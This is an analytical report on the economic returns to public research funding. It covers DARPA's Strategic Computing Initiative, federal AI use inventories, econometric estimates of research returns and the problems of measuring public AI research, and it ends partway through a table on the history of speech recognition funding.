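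### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Historians have examined one large AI portfolio as a whole: DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to create intelligent machines that ran from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the initiative based on interviews and internal records. The two historians found no accounting of the initiative's cost during their research, but Roland eventually obtained one through a freedom of information request, which put the total at $1,000,417,775.68.

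The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and let the uses emerge from the research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, supported the research but didn't think Congress would pay for it in that form, so he insisted on concrete military applications. The final plan had one for each service: a robot scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

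Cooper also warned Congress about Japan's AI program, although he had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind. He later said he had used the argument "unabashedly".

DARPA thus committed to the applications before anyone knew whether the technology could support them. Some experts had doubts early on. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist on a Pentagon advisory panel, complained that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able".

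The Good Science Project, a group interested in how to fund research well, later traced what became of the three applications.

| Application | What the 1983 plan promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Passed its early driving demonstrations; DARPA canceled it in April 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | Monitor the aircraft and advise the pilot on tactics in real time | Worked in a simulator at a sixth of the necessary speed in 1988; never entered service |
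| Battle management (Navy) | Assess enemy forces, compare strike options and draft plans | In use at Pearl Harbor by 1987; cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes |

The land vehicle shows how selection can begin before any evaluation. DARPA invited the press to watch and kept adding demonstrations, so the contractor, Martin Marietta, concentrated on passing the next one. Some of the vehicle's obstacle-avoidance software worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. Anyone who saw only the demonstrations would have greatly overestimated the vehicle's abilities. The first phase cost over $13 million. The Army had never seen much need for a robot scout.

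One clear success in three is a respectable result for such ambitious projects, but Kahn's draft budget of May 1983 gave the applications only $130.5 million out of $689 million, or about a fifth. Most of the money was for basic technology, where the results were also mixed.

Roland and Shiman found that the work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. By 1989, one system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speed. The greatest disappointments were computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), which had looked the most promising.

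The program also helped make massively parallel computers practical. These machines divide a problem among many processors, sometimes thousands. But they had limited commercial success. The best-known maker, Thinking Machines, sold 90% of its computers to federal agencies or defense contractors before it went bankrupt, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology.

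Alic thought it would be "misleading to label the undertaking a failure", partly because there are few good measures for such a varied program. Roland and Shiman concluded that the program never achieved machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program. That seems fair, though it only compares the program with others. Neither the book nor the review puts a dollar value on the benefits, so the portfolio has no return ratio, even though its cost is known to the cent.

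DARPA had little interest in publicizing the overall result. It quietly dropped the name Strategic Computing and moved on to a new goal, high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman write that the agency's directors never mention the program in the "litany of agency successes" they present to Congress at budget time.

DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew the funding before they finished. Howard Frank, by then in charge of the computing office, saw no benefit in sponsoring it, because a favorable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. An agency that reasons this way will never fund an independent history. Roland and his university covered the shortfall, which allowed the book to be completed.

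One part of the program, DART, did become famous, and its reputation has outlasted that of the much larger portfolio it came from. DART was one of four small applications that a new manager added late, apparently because Congress might soon ask what the billion dollars had bought. Roland and Shiman repeat the payback claim in yet another form, in which DART "is said" to have justified all the AI spending under Strategic Computing.

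### When one success can pay for everything

Research funders can reasonably reply that a high failure rate is normal and even desirable. Roland and Shiman put DARPA's at perhaps 85%. A few research projects produce most of the value, and the same is true of patents and venture capital investments. A funder who avoids failures will therefore also miss the projects whose returns could have covered the losses.

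Suppose that each of the 20 programs in the invented portfolio has, before it starts, a 5% chance of returning $900 million, a 15% chance of returning $60 million and an 80% chance of returning nothing. Each program costs $50 million and has an expected return of $54 million ($45 million plus $9 million). A reviewer who approved only programs that were likely to succeed would reject all 20, and the government would give up an expected gain of $80 million.

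Funders also can't reliably tell in advance which project will succeed. While Martin Marietta was building the land vehicle, DARPA set aside $1.2 million for Carnegie Mellon University to build two smaller research vehicles called NavLabs. The university didn't have to prepare for constant public demonstrations, so it could test slow but promising methods. In 1988, a graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, described a neural network that learned to steer from images of roads. By 1995, a later version of the vehicle had crossed the United States, driving itself 98% of the way, as the Good Science Project recounts. A reviewer who looked only at the main contract in 1988 would have judged the work on autonomous driving a failure just as the cheaper project was starting to produce results.

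The portfolio argument is right, but it supports a specific return figure only under certain conditions. First, the funder must subtract the cost of everything needed to get the big success's benefit. If agencies had to spend another $150 million to put the best invented program into use, its net benefit would be $750 million and the portfolio's ratio would fall to 0.93:1.

The success must also be one that would not have happened without the program. Suppose the $900 million is $90 million a year for ten years, and a private company would have produced the same technology five years later. The program then added only the first five years of value, or $450 million, and the portfolio's ratio is 0.63:1. This condition is especially hard for a famous success to meet, because a technology that valuable usually attracts other developers. Companies and other funders were also working on speech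 recognition and parallel computing in the 1980s, so Strategic Computing isn't responsible for all the later value of either.

Finally, the funder must define the portfolio before the results are in. Otherwise it can leave out failures, as in the 2.16:1 example, or include successes that began elsewhere. Strategic Computing's most useful investments included MOSIS, a service that manufactured small batches of chips designed by researchers. But Kahn had launched MOSIS in 1979, four years before the program started. An analyst could count the later spending on MOSIS and the benefits that this spending added, but it would be wrong to credit Strategic Computing with everything MOSIS achieved.

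Even a portfolio that meets all these conditions may be weak evidence of how good the funder is. With the probabilities above, and if the programs succeed or fail independently, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 returns $900 million, in which case the funder will almost certainly lose most of its money. There is a 26% chance that two or more do, which would give a ratio of at least 1.8:1. A funder could therefore look very bad or very good without choosing any differently. With 100 programs, the chance of having no big success falls below 1%, but the ratio still has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Results over several decades are much better evidence than one round of funding.

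The portfolio argument can also become an excuse, since a funder can always say that the big success is still to come. Roland and Shiman recommended that Congress require a review after any project on the scale of Strategic Computing. Such a review could record what each part of the project cost and produced, without having to punish failure. Assessing the portfolio argument requires this information.

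### What government AI inventories record

US federal agencies must produce a public inventory of their AI uses each year, which could serve as a list of the whole portfolio. The 2025 inventory contains about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted 1,479 uses that agencies had not yet deployed, 440 pilots, 1,040 in operation and 314 retired. That is nearly one retired use for every three in operation, which is useful to know when an agency advertises only the ones that work. Retirement doesn't always mean failure, though, because an agency may have replaced a tool with a better one.

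The inventory contains much less information about results. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report the benefits they expect from each use, but it has no field for the benefits they measured, the cost, or the reason for retiring a system. GAO's auditors explained why the Department of Veterans Affairs had dropped its tool for analyzing survey responses, but agencies don't have to give such a reason in the inventory. Agencies also report common uses such as drafting and summarizing text only as general categories, so the inventory can't show whether a particular AI office assistant was worth its price.

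Failures also disappear from the list quickly. An agency has to report a retired use in one inventory and can then leave it out of later ones. OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory, so a project that an agency starts and abandons between two inventories may never appear. OMB does, however, forbid agencies to withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment.

A reader could try to rebuild the full portfolio by comparing the lists from different years, but some agencies don't give their entries permanent identifiers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries by agency and name and linked just over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 total. The rest may have been renamed or removed.

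Changes in reporting also make the totals hard to compare. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency began to include research and development uses, a spokeswoman told FedScoop. GAO also found incomplete or inaccurate information in the fiscal 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research, so a modern equivalent of the Strategic Computing Initiative would not appear in it. OMB could make the inventory far more useful for the civilian systems it covers by adding fields for cost, measured results and the reason for retirement, and by keeping retired systems listed permanently.

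## Methods that can estimate the return on public research

Strategic Computing has no return ratio because nobody put a dollar value on its benefits. Economists who study a whole country's research have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the benefits are too scattered to list. Most of them therefore look for changes in research funding and measure what happens afterwards to patents, productivity or incomes.

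Long delays make the return on public research difficult to estimate. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, explain the methods of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of budget decisions for Congress. They expect agencies to spend about three-quarters of a research appropriation within two years and the rest within seven. The effect on productivity then grows for about 15 years and fades over the next 15. So much else changes in three decades that a simple before-and-after comparison is nearly useless.

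Research also has spillovers, which are effects on people who neither did the work nor paid for it. Satellite navigation depends on general relativity, a benefit no analyst in 1915 could have included in an estimate. Some spillovers are losses. A firm with a better product takes customers from its rivals, and two laboratories may race to the same result and duplicate each other's spending.

Funders try to pick promising work, so the scientists they choose would probably have done better than the rejected ones even without the money. An analyst who simply compares the two groups therefore counts the effect of the funder's selection as an effect of the grants.

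Older studies mostly added up the costs and benefits of particular inventions. The best known, a 1958 study of hybrid corn by the economist Zvi Griliches, found a benefit of about $7 for each dollar of research. The 37 industrial innovations covered by two later studies had a median social return of 71% a year. But economists have rarely done case studies of failures, so these figures mostly reflect successes, as a minister's best examples do.

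### Growth accounting

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid choosing cases by treating the entire economy as one portfolio. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, spends $2.70 of it on research and grows by 1.8% a year per person. One year's research makes it $1.80 a year richer, permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, $1.80 a year forever is worth $36 today, and $36 ÷ $2.70 is 13.3. In symbols, the ratio is

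(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

where *g* is the growth rate of income per person, *r* the discount rate, *x* research spending and *y* income.

The same formula follows if research is assumed to stop forever. Income would then stay at *y* instead of growing to *y*e^(gt) after *t* years. The present value of the lost income is *yg* ÷ [*r*(*r* − *g*)]. Research spending would otherwise grow with the economy, so the present value of the money saved is *x* ÷ (*r* − *g*). Dividing the lost income by the money saved cancels *r* − *g* and leaves the ratio above.

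The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes only one assumption from the baseline. The British figure comes from applying the formula to the Treasury's new headline rate, and the other figures are from Jones and Summers.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 5% discount rate, immediate benefits | $13.3 |
| 7% discount rate, as in OMB's guidance | $9.5 |
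| 3% discount rate, as in Britain since October 2026 | $22.2 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Net private investment also counts as a cost | $5.3 |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.0 |
| True growth is 0.65 points a year higher than the statistics show | $18.1 |

A delay of *D* years multiplies the benefit by e^(−(r − g)D). Jones and Summers use 5% for *r* − *g*, so a ten-year delay reduces the benefit by 39%. They consider 6.5 years a reasonable average across all types of research, although basic research takes much longer than product development. A 6.5-year delay gives a benefit of $9.6.

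The rows on investment matter more. A new chip design is worth nothing until somebody builds a factory to make it, so it seems wrong to give research all the credit for growth that also needed the factory. Research costs 2.7% of US income. Adding net private investment of 4.0% raises the cost of growth to 6.7%, and using a broader measure of the necessary investment raises it to 9.0%.

Jones and Summers conclude that it is difficult to find an average return below $4, even under very conservative assumptions. But when a 7% discount rate, a ten-year delay and the broader investment cost are combined, the formula gives about $2.40. If half of all growth also came from ideas that nobody paid for, such as workers finding better ways to do their jobs, the return falls to about $1.20. That combination is too pessimistic because it leaves out everything that raises the return. For instance, national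 income hardly reflects longer lives, and Jones and Summers show that counting them could raise the baseline to between $16 and $32.

These figures are averages, but a budget decision depends on the marginal return. In the simplest growth models, adding 10% more researchers raises the growth rate by 10%, so the marginal return equals the average. But countries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same pace, which suggests diminishing returns. Models that allow for this give a marginal return between $3.70 and $11.40. The lowest figure assumes that doubling the research effort would raise its output by only 17%. These estimates all start from the $13.3 baseline. Applying the correction behind the lowest one to the $4.0 in the table leaves only about $1.10.

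The main weakness is that Jones and Summers assume the link between research and growth rather than measuring what happened when spending rose or fell. The economist Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the method also combines public and private research, so it can't show whether government research does better or worse than the average. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving used the approach for its own estimate and reported substantial uncertainty about how much weight to put on the result.

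The inputs also change over time. With growth of 1.2% and research at 3.5% of income, the baseline would be $6.9. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* describes suggestive evidence that the return on all research has fallen since the early 2000s, though it is probably still several dollars per dollar spent.

### Changes in government budgets

To measure the effect of public research directly, an economist needs budget changes that had nothing to do with the state of the economy. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, last revised December 2025) looks for them in the budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. Fieldhouse and Mertens found 257 significant changes and read budget documents, committee reports, speeches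 and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They excluded 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra health research funding in the 2009 stimulus package. The others had reasons like Sputnik, President Nixon's "war on cancer" and the arms race.

They then followed the economy for 15 years after each change. Their main measure was total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. They controlled for earlier productivity, private research and stock prices, in case Congress tends to fund research when technology is already about to advance quickly.

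The results are for an increase in civilian research funding large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1%. (Research capital is the accumulated value of past research, minus what has become obsolete.) Productivity didn't change for several years, then rose slowly and was about 0.2% higher by the end. The number of researchers and an index of valuable patents rose before productivity did. This order makes the result more believable, because it's what one would expect if the money was paying for discoveries.

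State and local governments also built more schools, roads and water systems after these increases, which accounts for part of the 0.2%. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed the estimated effect of that construction, which left 0.11%. Government research capital is worth about $6 for every $100 of output, so 1% of it is 6 cents, and 0.11% of output is 11 cents. Each dollar of research capital therefore adds about $1.80 to output every year that it lasts, a return of about 180%. Their estimates of this return range from 140% to 210% a year, depending on the specification.

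Research capital loses roughly 16% of its value each year, so converting these annual rates into a benefit-cost ratio means including the cost of replacing what is lost. Maintaining a dollar of research capital forever costs $1 now and 16 cents a year, a present value of $3.29 at a 7% discount rate. At the preferred return of 171%, the benefit has a present value of $24.43, which gives a ratio of 7.4:1. The other estimates give ratios between 6.1:1 and 9.1:1.

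Much of the estimate's precision comes from the space race. The estimate barely changes when Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, but the margin of error becomes much wider. If they drop the years around 1960, the result is only marginally significant. The main assumption is that their controls account for every other reason why productivity might rise 15 years after a budget increase, and nobody can fully verify that.

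They found no such effect for defense research. Their estimates of its effect on productivity range from clearly negative to strongly positive, with margins of error too wide to show even the direction. There is good reason to expect smaller spillovers from defense research, because the military keeps much of it secret. Up to 66 cents of each extra defense dollar also went to developing products, while civilian increases put more into basic and applied research. But defense research may also take longer than 15 years to reach the rest of the economy. Either way, the civilian return can't support a claim about DARPA, which is funded from the defense budget.

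### Official budget estimates

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has used this kind of evidence to estimate the effect of a larger research budget. Its *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects the Economy* (2025) considers an extra $30 billion a year for ten years, an increase of about a third over what the government spent on civilian research in 2024. CBO estimates that this would raise national income by 0.1% in 2035 and 0.8% in 2055.

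Whether the research reduces or increases the deficit depends on how Congress pays for it and on the period measured. CBO estimates that if Congress cuts other spending that isn't investment to pay for the research, the deficit over the first ten years is $31 billion smaller. If Congress borrows the money, the deficit over those years is $303 billion larger, because interest costs and lost private investment offset the early gains. Over 30 years, even borrowing for the research reduces the total deficit, by 1.1%. CBO expects a cut in research funding of the same size to have roughly the opposite effects. It did not assess defense research.

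Fieldhouse and Mertens report that CBO's benefit per dollar is $7.60, very close to their own $7.43. The two figures do not independently confirm each other, because CBO relied partly on Fieldhouse and Mertens in 2025, and the 2026 working paper takes the timing of the benefits and the response of private funders mainly from them.

Campbell and colleagues also built a second method to cross-check the first. They estimate how many additional researchers federal money supports, how educated those researchers are, and how much each adds to productivity. This is a good idea because it uses different evidence on what a researcher contributes, mainly from a study of inventors who moved between countries. But the number of additional researchers and new doctorates again comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens. Campbell and colleagues also assume that a researcher who doesn't patent contributes half as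 much as one who does, and they acknowledge that the literature offers little basis for any particular number.

More independent evidence comes from two other recent studies that Campbell and colleagues compare with it. Antolin-Diaz and Surico studied unexpected changes in government research spending and found a larger effect on productivity. Gazzani and colleagues found a smaller one, but they counted only research that led to patents. In all three studies, most of the benefit comes late, so it is unlikely to appear within one or two terms of office.

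### Funding rules and cutoffs

National data can't show which grants work, so economists who study that question look for natural experiments inside funding programs, where a rule gives money to some applicants and not to others of almost the same quality.

Suppose an agency scores 100 proposals and can afford to fund 30. The proposals ranked 29th and 30th are probably about as good as those ranked 31st and 32nd, so a later difference between them should mostly come from the grant. With enough competitions, an economist can average the differences across many such pairs. Comparing all 30 winners with all 70 losers would mix the effect of the money with the quality of the proposals.

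Sabrina Howell used this design to study the Energy Department's grants to small firms. Firms that narrowly won an early-stage grant were more likely to raise venture capital afterwards than firms that narrowly lost. Howell and three colleagues then applied it to two kinds of Air Force competition: traditional ones, in which the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, and open ones, in which firms could propose whatever they thought it might need. Winning an open competition helped firms attract private investors and further military contracts, while winning a traditional one had no detectable effect on either. A single average return for defense research may therefore hide programs that work well.

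Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied NIH grants, which pay for most of the government's biomedical research. NIH review committees rank applications against others in the same committee, but the money belongs to separate institutes, many of which cover particular diseases. One application can therefore win funding while an equally good one does not, because of the competition they happened to face. The additional funding led private companies to take out more patents.

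Some states add their own money to federal energy grants, so firms in those states receive more for reasons unrelated to the project. Myers and Lanahan used this difference to look for benefits to other firms working on similar technologies, and they found spillovers that Fieldhouse and Mertens describe as large.

These designs come closest to measuring what a budget office needs to know, because a proposal just below the cutoff is the one that the next dollar would fund. They also require fewer assumptions than any study of the whole economy. But their results are in patents, sales or venture capital, and Campbell and colleagues found it difficult to convert the patent results into dollars of benefit. Patents vary widely in value, from one that protects a major drug to one that protects a minor change to a bottle cap.

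The comparison can also mislead when winners and losers compete for the same customers. Suppose a grant raises the winner's sales by $2 million, of which $1 million would otherwise have gone to the firm that narrowly lost. The gap between the two firms' sales then grows by $3 million, but their combined sales rise by only $1 million.

### Private research: crowding out or crowding in

If a company would have paid for a project anyway, a government grant for it adds no research. Economists call this crowding out, because public money replaces private money. A public discovery can also make it worthwhile for companies to do research of their own, which is called crowding in.

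A review of the evidence up to 2000 was inconclusive about which effect was stronger. Most later studies have found crowding in. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen compared industries across OECD countries (mostly rich democracies), using changes in defense research funding, which governments tend to make for military reasons. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5% to 6%. Their main assumption is that governments do not direct defense money to industries that were about to expand anyway.

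CBO estimates that a dollar of federal civilian research draws in 25 cents from other funders. The industry result would imply a much larger effect if it applied to the whole US economy. American businesses paid for 75% of the country's research in 2022 and the federal government for 18%, so each public dollar would draw in more than two private ones. The result probably doesn't apply that widely, because an industry that wins a defense contract may hire engineers away from other industries, and a comparison between industries would count the research gained in one but not all the research lost in the others.

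The evidence on defense research is also hard to reconcile. Moretti and colleagues found that it raised productivity, but Fieldhouse and Mertens could not detect a lasting effect. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, private research capital rises by up to 85 cents for each dollar of defense research capital after about five years, but later falls below its starting level.

The 25 cents of private spending that a public dollar crowds in is also a cost to society, though crowding in is often presented as a pure bonus. An analyst who counts the benefits of the private research should therefore divide total benefits by $1.25, not by the public dollar alone.

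### Spillovers between firms

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen measured spillovers firm by firm. They estimated how each American company's research affected companies that use similar technology, which can learn from it, and companies that sell similar products, which can lose customers because of it. One company can be in both groups. They used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research to isolate differences in research spending that did not depend on a company's own prospects. They estimated a social return of 55% a year and a private return of about 21%, so companies keep well under half of the gain from their research, which is the usual economic argument for subsidizing it.

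*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura 2026) argues that this kind of calculation treats lost customers incorrectly. Bloom and colleagues assume that sales taken from a rival are only a transfer, but Okumura points out that companies charge different markups over their costs. For example, a worker might earn $1 at either of two companies but produce goods worth $1.10 at the innovator and $1.40 at its rival. If the innovator expands and hires that worker, society loses 30 cents of output that appears in neither company's wage bill. Small innovators usually have lower markups than their rivals, so their expansion often causes this loss.

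Okumura nevertheless finds a larger gap between social and private returns. The social return is 6.24 times the private one, compared with 2.62 when he applies the older accounting to the same economy. Most of the difference comes from his lower estimate of the private return, because the older method credits the innovator with the full value of the sales its rivals lose. The multiple compares two returns and does not include the cost of the research, so it does not mean that a dollar of research returns $6.24.

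He also estimates that a dollar of research costs society $1.20, averaged over the US economy. The people and equipment used for research could have produced something else, and customers would have paid more for it than the wages and rents involved. If public research takes people and equipment from the rest of the economy in the same way, Fieldhouse and Mertens's $7.43 falls to about $6.20. Adding OMB's 25% allowance for the cost of raising taxes lowers it to about $5, though the two corrections may overlap.

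The figures come from a model of public companies in 2015, so they depend on how well the model describes competition. They also concern private research. Okumura's most useful finding for public policy may be how much the return to society depends on knowledge passing between companies. Nearly all research by small innovators is worthwhile when these spillovers are counted, but almost all of it would cost society more than it returns if there were none.

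### Whether new money buys research or higher pay

A serious objection to most of these estimates is that more research spending may raise scientists' pay rather than the amount of research they do. Scientists take years to train, so if a government suddenly doubles a research budget, laboratories may end up competing for the same people. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in the 1990s that much of the government's research spending had gone into higher pay for scientists and engineers. Paying someone more for the same work transfers money from taxpayers without producing any new discoveries.

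Campbell and colleagues estimate that 54% of federal spending on civilian research pays for labor. If half of the labor share of a budget increase went to raises, 27 cents of each new dollar would buy no research, and a return of 7.4:1 would fall to 5.4:1. The historical estimates may partly miss this effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust research spending for the price of research, which presumably reflects scientists' pay, so the adjustment could remove money lost to higher wages from their measure of spending.

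The best reply is that the number of scientists grows when research funding does. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, the same increase in civilian research funding that raised productivity by 0.2% also raised the number of researchers by up to 0.5% within three to eight years. After about ten years, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1% higher. Higher pay may be part of the reason, since it encourages students to choose science. Jones and Summers add that the main constraint is limited exposure to research careers rather than a lack of talent, and that policies on immigration, education and career exposure could expand the supply.

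Campbell and colleagues count only what the doctorate adds to each additional graduate's research, though, because they assume that all of the additional doctoral graduates would have worked as researchers anyway, with less training. The rise in the total number of researchers also disappeared as funding fell back.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to sudden, short-lived increases. When a budget grows steadily, universities have time to train people, and students have some confidence that the jobs will exist when they graduate. A return estimated from past budgets, most of which changed gradually, is likely to be too high for an emergency program that has to hire everyone at once.

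### How far the estimates agree

| Study | Outcome | Research covered | Which dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Summers | Income per person | All US research, public and private | Average, with models of the next dollar |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Productivity | US civilian public research | Past budget changes |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Private patents | US health grants | Grants that depended on funding rules |
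| Howell | Venture capital | Energy grants to small firms | Grants near the cutoff |
| Moretti and colleagues | Private research, productivity | Public research in OECD countries | Changes in defense research |
| Bloom and colleagues | Company output | US private research | Changes in tax breaks |
| Okumura | Welfare | US private research | Small changes in a model |

The studies all find that society gains more from research than those who do it, and most find that public money adds to private research. This agreement deserves considerable weight because the methods have different weaknesses. A flaw in a study based on the history of congressional budgets would not affect one that compares firms on either side of a grant cutoff.

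They agree much less on the size of the return. In one check, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that if all research returns 67% a year, as in Jones and Summers's baseline, civilian public research returns 171% and defense research returns nothing, then private research must return about 56%, almost exactly what Bloom and colleagues found. Their companion paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, also concludes that the high public return broadly fits the rest of the evidence. But the 67% is based on the assumption that research brings benefits immediately. With Jones and Summers's own middle estimate of the delay, it drops to 20%, and the same calculation would give private research a negative return, so the match with Bloom and colleagues is probably partly a coincidence.

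US civilian research as a whole probably returns several dollars per dollar spent. About 5:1 is a reasonable central estimate after allowing for the cost of taxes and the other uses of scientists' time, but the ratio could easily be 2:1 or 10:1. None of these studies isolates AI research.

Productivity also measures only part of what the public receives. More than half of federal civilian research spending goes to biomedical research, whose main purpose is to help people live longer, healthier lives. A drug that gives retired people five more good years may add almost nothing to business productivity, so estimates based on productivity could substantially understate the value of health research.

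These estimates also leave out benefits abroad. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) tracks productivity in 69 other countries after changes in American research budgets. Productivity rose there too, mostly in poorer countries, and a rough calculation puts the worldwide return on civilian research at about twice the domestic return. Under OMB's rule on effects abroad, about half of that worldwide return would not appear in the main result.

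## What the evidence says about public AI research

No credible estimate of the return on public AI research specifically has turned up. One may exist, but the people best placed to know about it write as if it doesn't. In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg argued in 2024 that most countries can't reliably track what they spend on such research, let alone what it returns. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has since awarded $10 million to a project that is still developing measures of how AI research affects jobs, skills and earnings, according to *Expanding the Industries of Ideas*, published by IRIS, a research institute at the University of Michigan.

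The closest available figure is a rough 5:1 return on US civilian research as a whole. It is a poor guide to the returns on past AI research, because most federal support for AI came from the Defense Department, and Fieldhouse and Mertens could not detect a lasting productivity effect from defense research. It suits today's civilian grants better, but the NSF says it provides only about 25% of federal support for university AI research.

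### Deciding what counts as AI spending

Without an agreed definition of AI, analysts can't agree on how much governments invest in it or how productive the research is. For example, a grant to find tumors with machine learning could count as AI research, medical research or both. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes a Stanford workshop where more than 150 experts repeatedly ran into this problem.

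Lane and colleagues cite federal AI spending of over $3 billion in 2022, but they describe such totals as only the best available estimates. IRIS's *Industries of Ideas Project Slides* (2024) started with people instead, and its preliminary data showed that 7,894 American researchers who had written AI papers had led 35,127 NSF awards worth $21.5 billion. Nearly half of these researchers had received money from more than one NSF directorate, so the total probably includes a lot of work that had little to do with AI. If only half of the $21.5 billion funded AI research, any return ratio based on the full amount should be twice as high.

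Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT research and development spending analysis* notes that official spending totals combine AI with other information technology research and leave out classified programs. An analyst who divides all the known benefits by the unclassified spending will overstate the return, although secrecy hides some benefits too.

The benefits are just as hard to define. Texas applied a new federal industry code for AI in 2024 and found 298 firms with 1,021 workers. Lane and colleagues count everyone in industries that employ AI researchers, which gives more than 36 million American workers. Texas has roughly a tenth of the country's workers, so geography explains very little of the difference. Most of the people in the larger count would have jobs without any AI research, so it can't be used to measure the benefit.

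National statistics may not help much either. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) points out that the latest international accounting standard treats AI as a distinct asset, but that statisticians still have trouble valuing the investment and what it produces.

### Following patents, papers and people

Patents are the most familiar way to trace public research money, but the result depends heavily on which patents count as linked to it. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, counted patents that universities, companies or other private bodies owned on inventions made in federally funded research. Its *Summary of Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* puts them at roughly 2% of US patents issued from 1981 to 2020. A study in the journal *Science* also counted looser links, such as a patent that cites funded work, and found that nearly a third of US patents rely on federal research, according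 to Fox Business' *Corporate innovations relying more on government funding, study finds*.

Missing disclosures can't explain much of that gap. A later article in *Science* found that 28% of patents from federally funded research don't disclose the funding. IPWatchdog's *Claims That Scientists are Underreporting Federal Support on Patents* (2024), an opinion piece, calls the article's method deeply flawed. Even if the finding is right, adding the missing patents would raise the 2% to only about 2.8%.

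Both patent figures cover all fields of technology. They are probably a worse guide to AI than to most other fields, because AI researchers often publish new methods openly, and companies can then use them without buying or licensing a patent.

Citations between papers capture some of public research's influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) matched about 49,800 AI papers with their funders and citations, and found that AI researchers increasingly cited work funded by large technology companies. Industry-funded papers tended to cite recent work and cited less of the research that industry had not funded. Dividing credit by citations would therefore give companies a growing share. They may deserve some of it, but the preference for recent papers hides the older public research those papers depend on.

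Lane and colleagues propose tracking the people involved in publicly funded research. They started with 3,143 leaders of NSF grants who had presented at major AI conferences, then used universities' spending records to find over 46,000 other people connected to those grants, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. Many will never publish a paper or file a patent, but they take what they learned to their next employer, a benefit that the other methods miss. The records come from more than 80 campuses and cover about 41% of federal research spending at universities.

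Many of these students probably went to companies. The share of new North American AI doctorates taking jobs in industry rose from 44.4% in 2010 to 65.7% in 2019, according to Stanford's annual AI Index (2021). The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers through US census data. Those who moved permanently from academia to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and patented much more. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. The study covers AI researchers regardless of who funded their work, so it offers little evidence about public funding in particular.

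Lane and colleagues suggest that the higher pay of people with AI research experience could count as a return on the research. One advantage of this measure is that administrative records already include pay. But professors pick promising students for AI projects, and promising students tend to earn well anyway, so some of the higher pay may not be a result of the research.

In the Ohio pilot of their project, the NSF reported that people in the "AI-exposed" part of Cincinnati's health care and social assistance sector earned 2.12 times as much as others in the sector. An employer counted as exposed if it had hired even one person with an AI research background. A large research hospital could easily meet that test, while a day-care center seldom would, and the hospital would pay better even without AI research. Comparing pay also leaves out spillovers.

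A better design would compare the students of researchers who narrowly won an AI grant with the students of those who narrowly lost. The employment records the project is assembling could make this possible. The project plans to add records from New Jersey first and then from eight to ten more states, so a national answer is years away.

### Dividing the credit for speech recognition

Histories of single technologies show more clearly who did what, although most are about technologies that worked. Speech recognition is a good case because the National Research Council recorded both its public and private funding up to the late 1990s.

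| Period | Public funding | Private funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | | Bell Laboratories works on recognizing single spoken digits |
| 1971–76 | DARPA spends $3 million a year on understanding continuous speech | IBM builds up its own research group |
| 1976–84 | DARPA ends the program after a dispute over its test results | IBM continues; an Exxon subsidiary enters the field and leaves |
| 1984 to late 1990s | DARPA resumes large-scale funding and runs annual evaluations | IBM, AT&T and smaller firms develop products |

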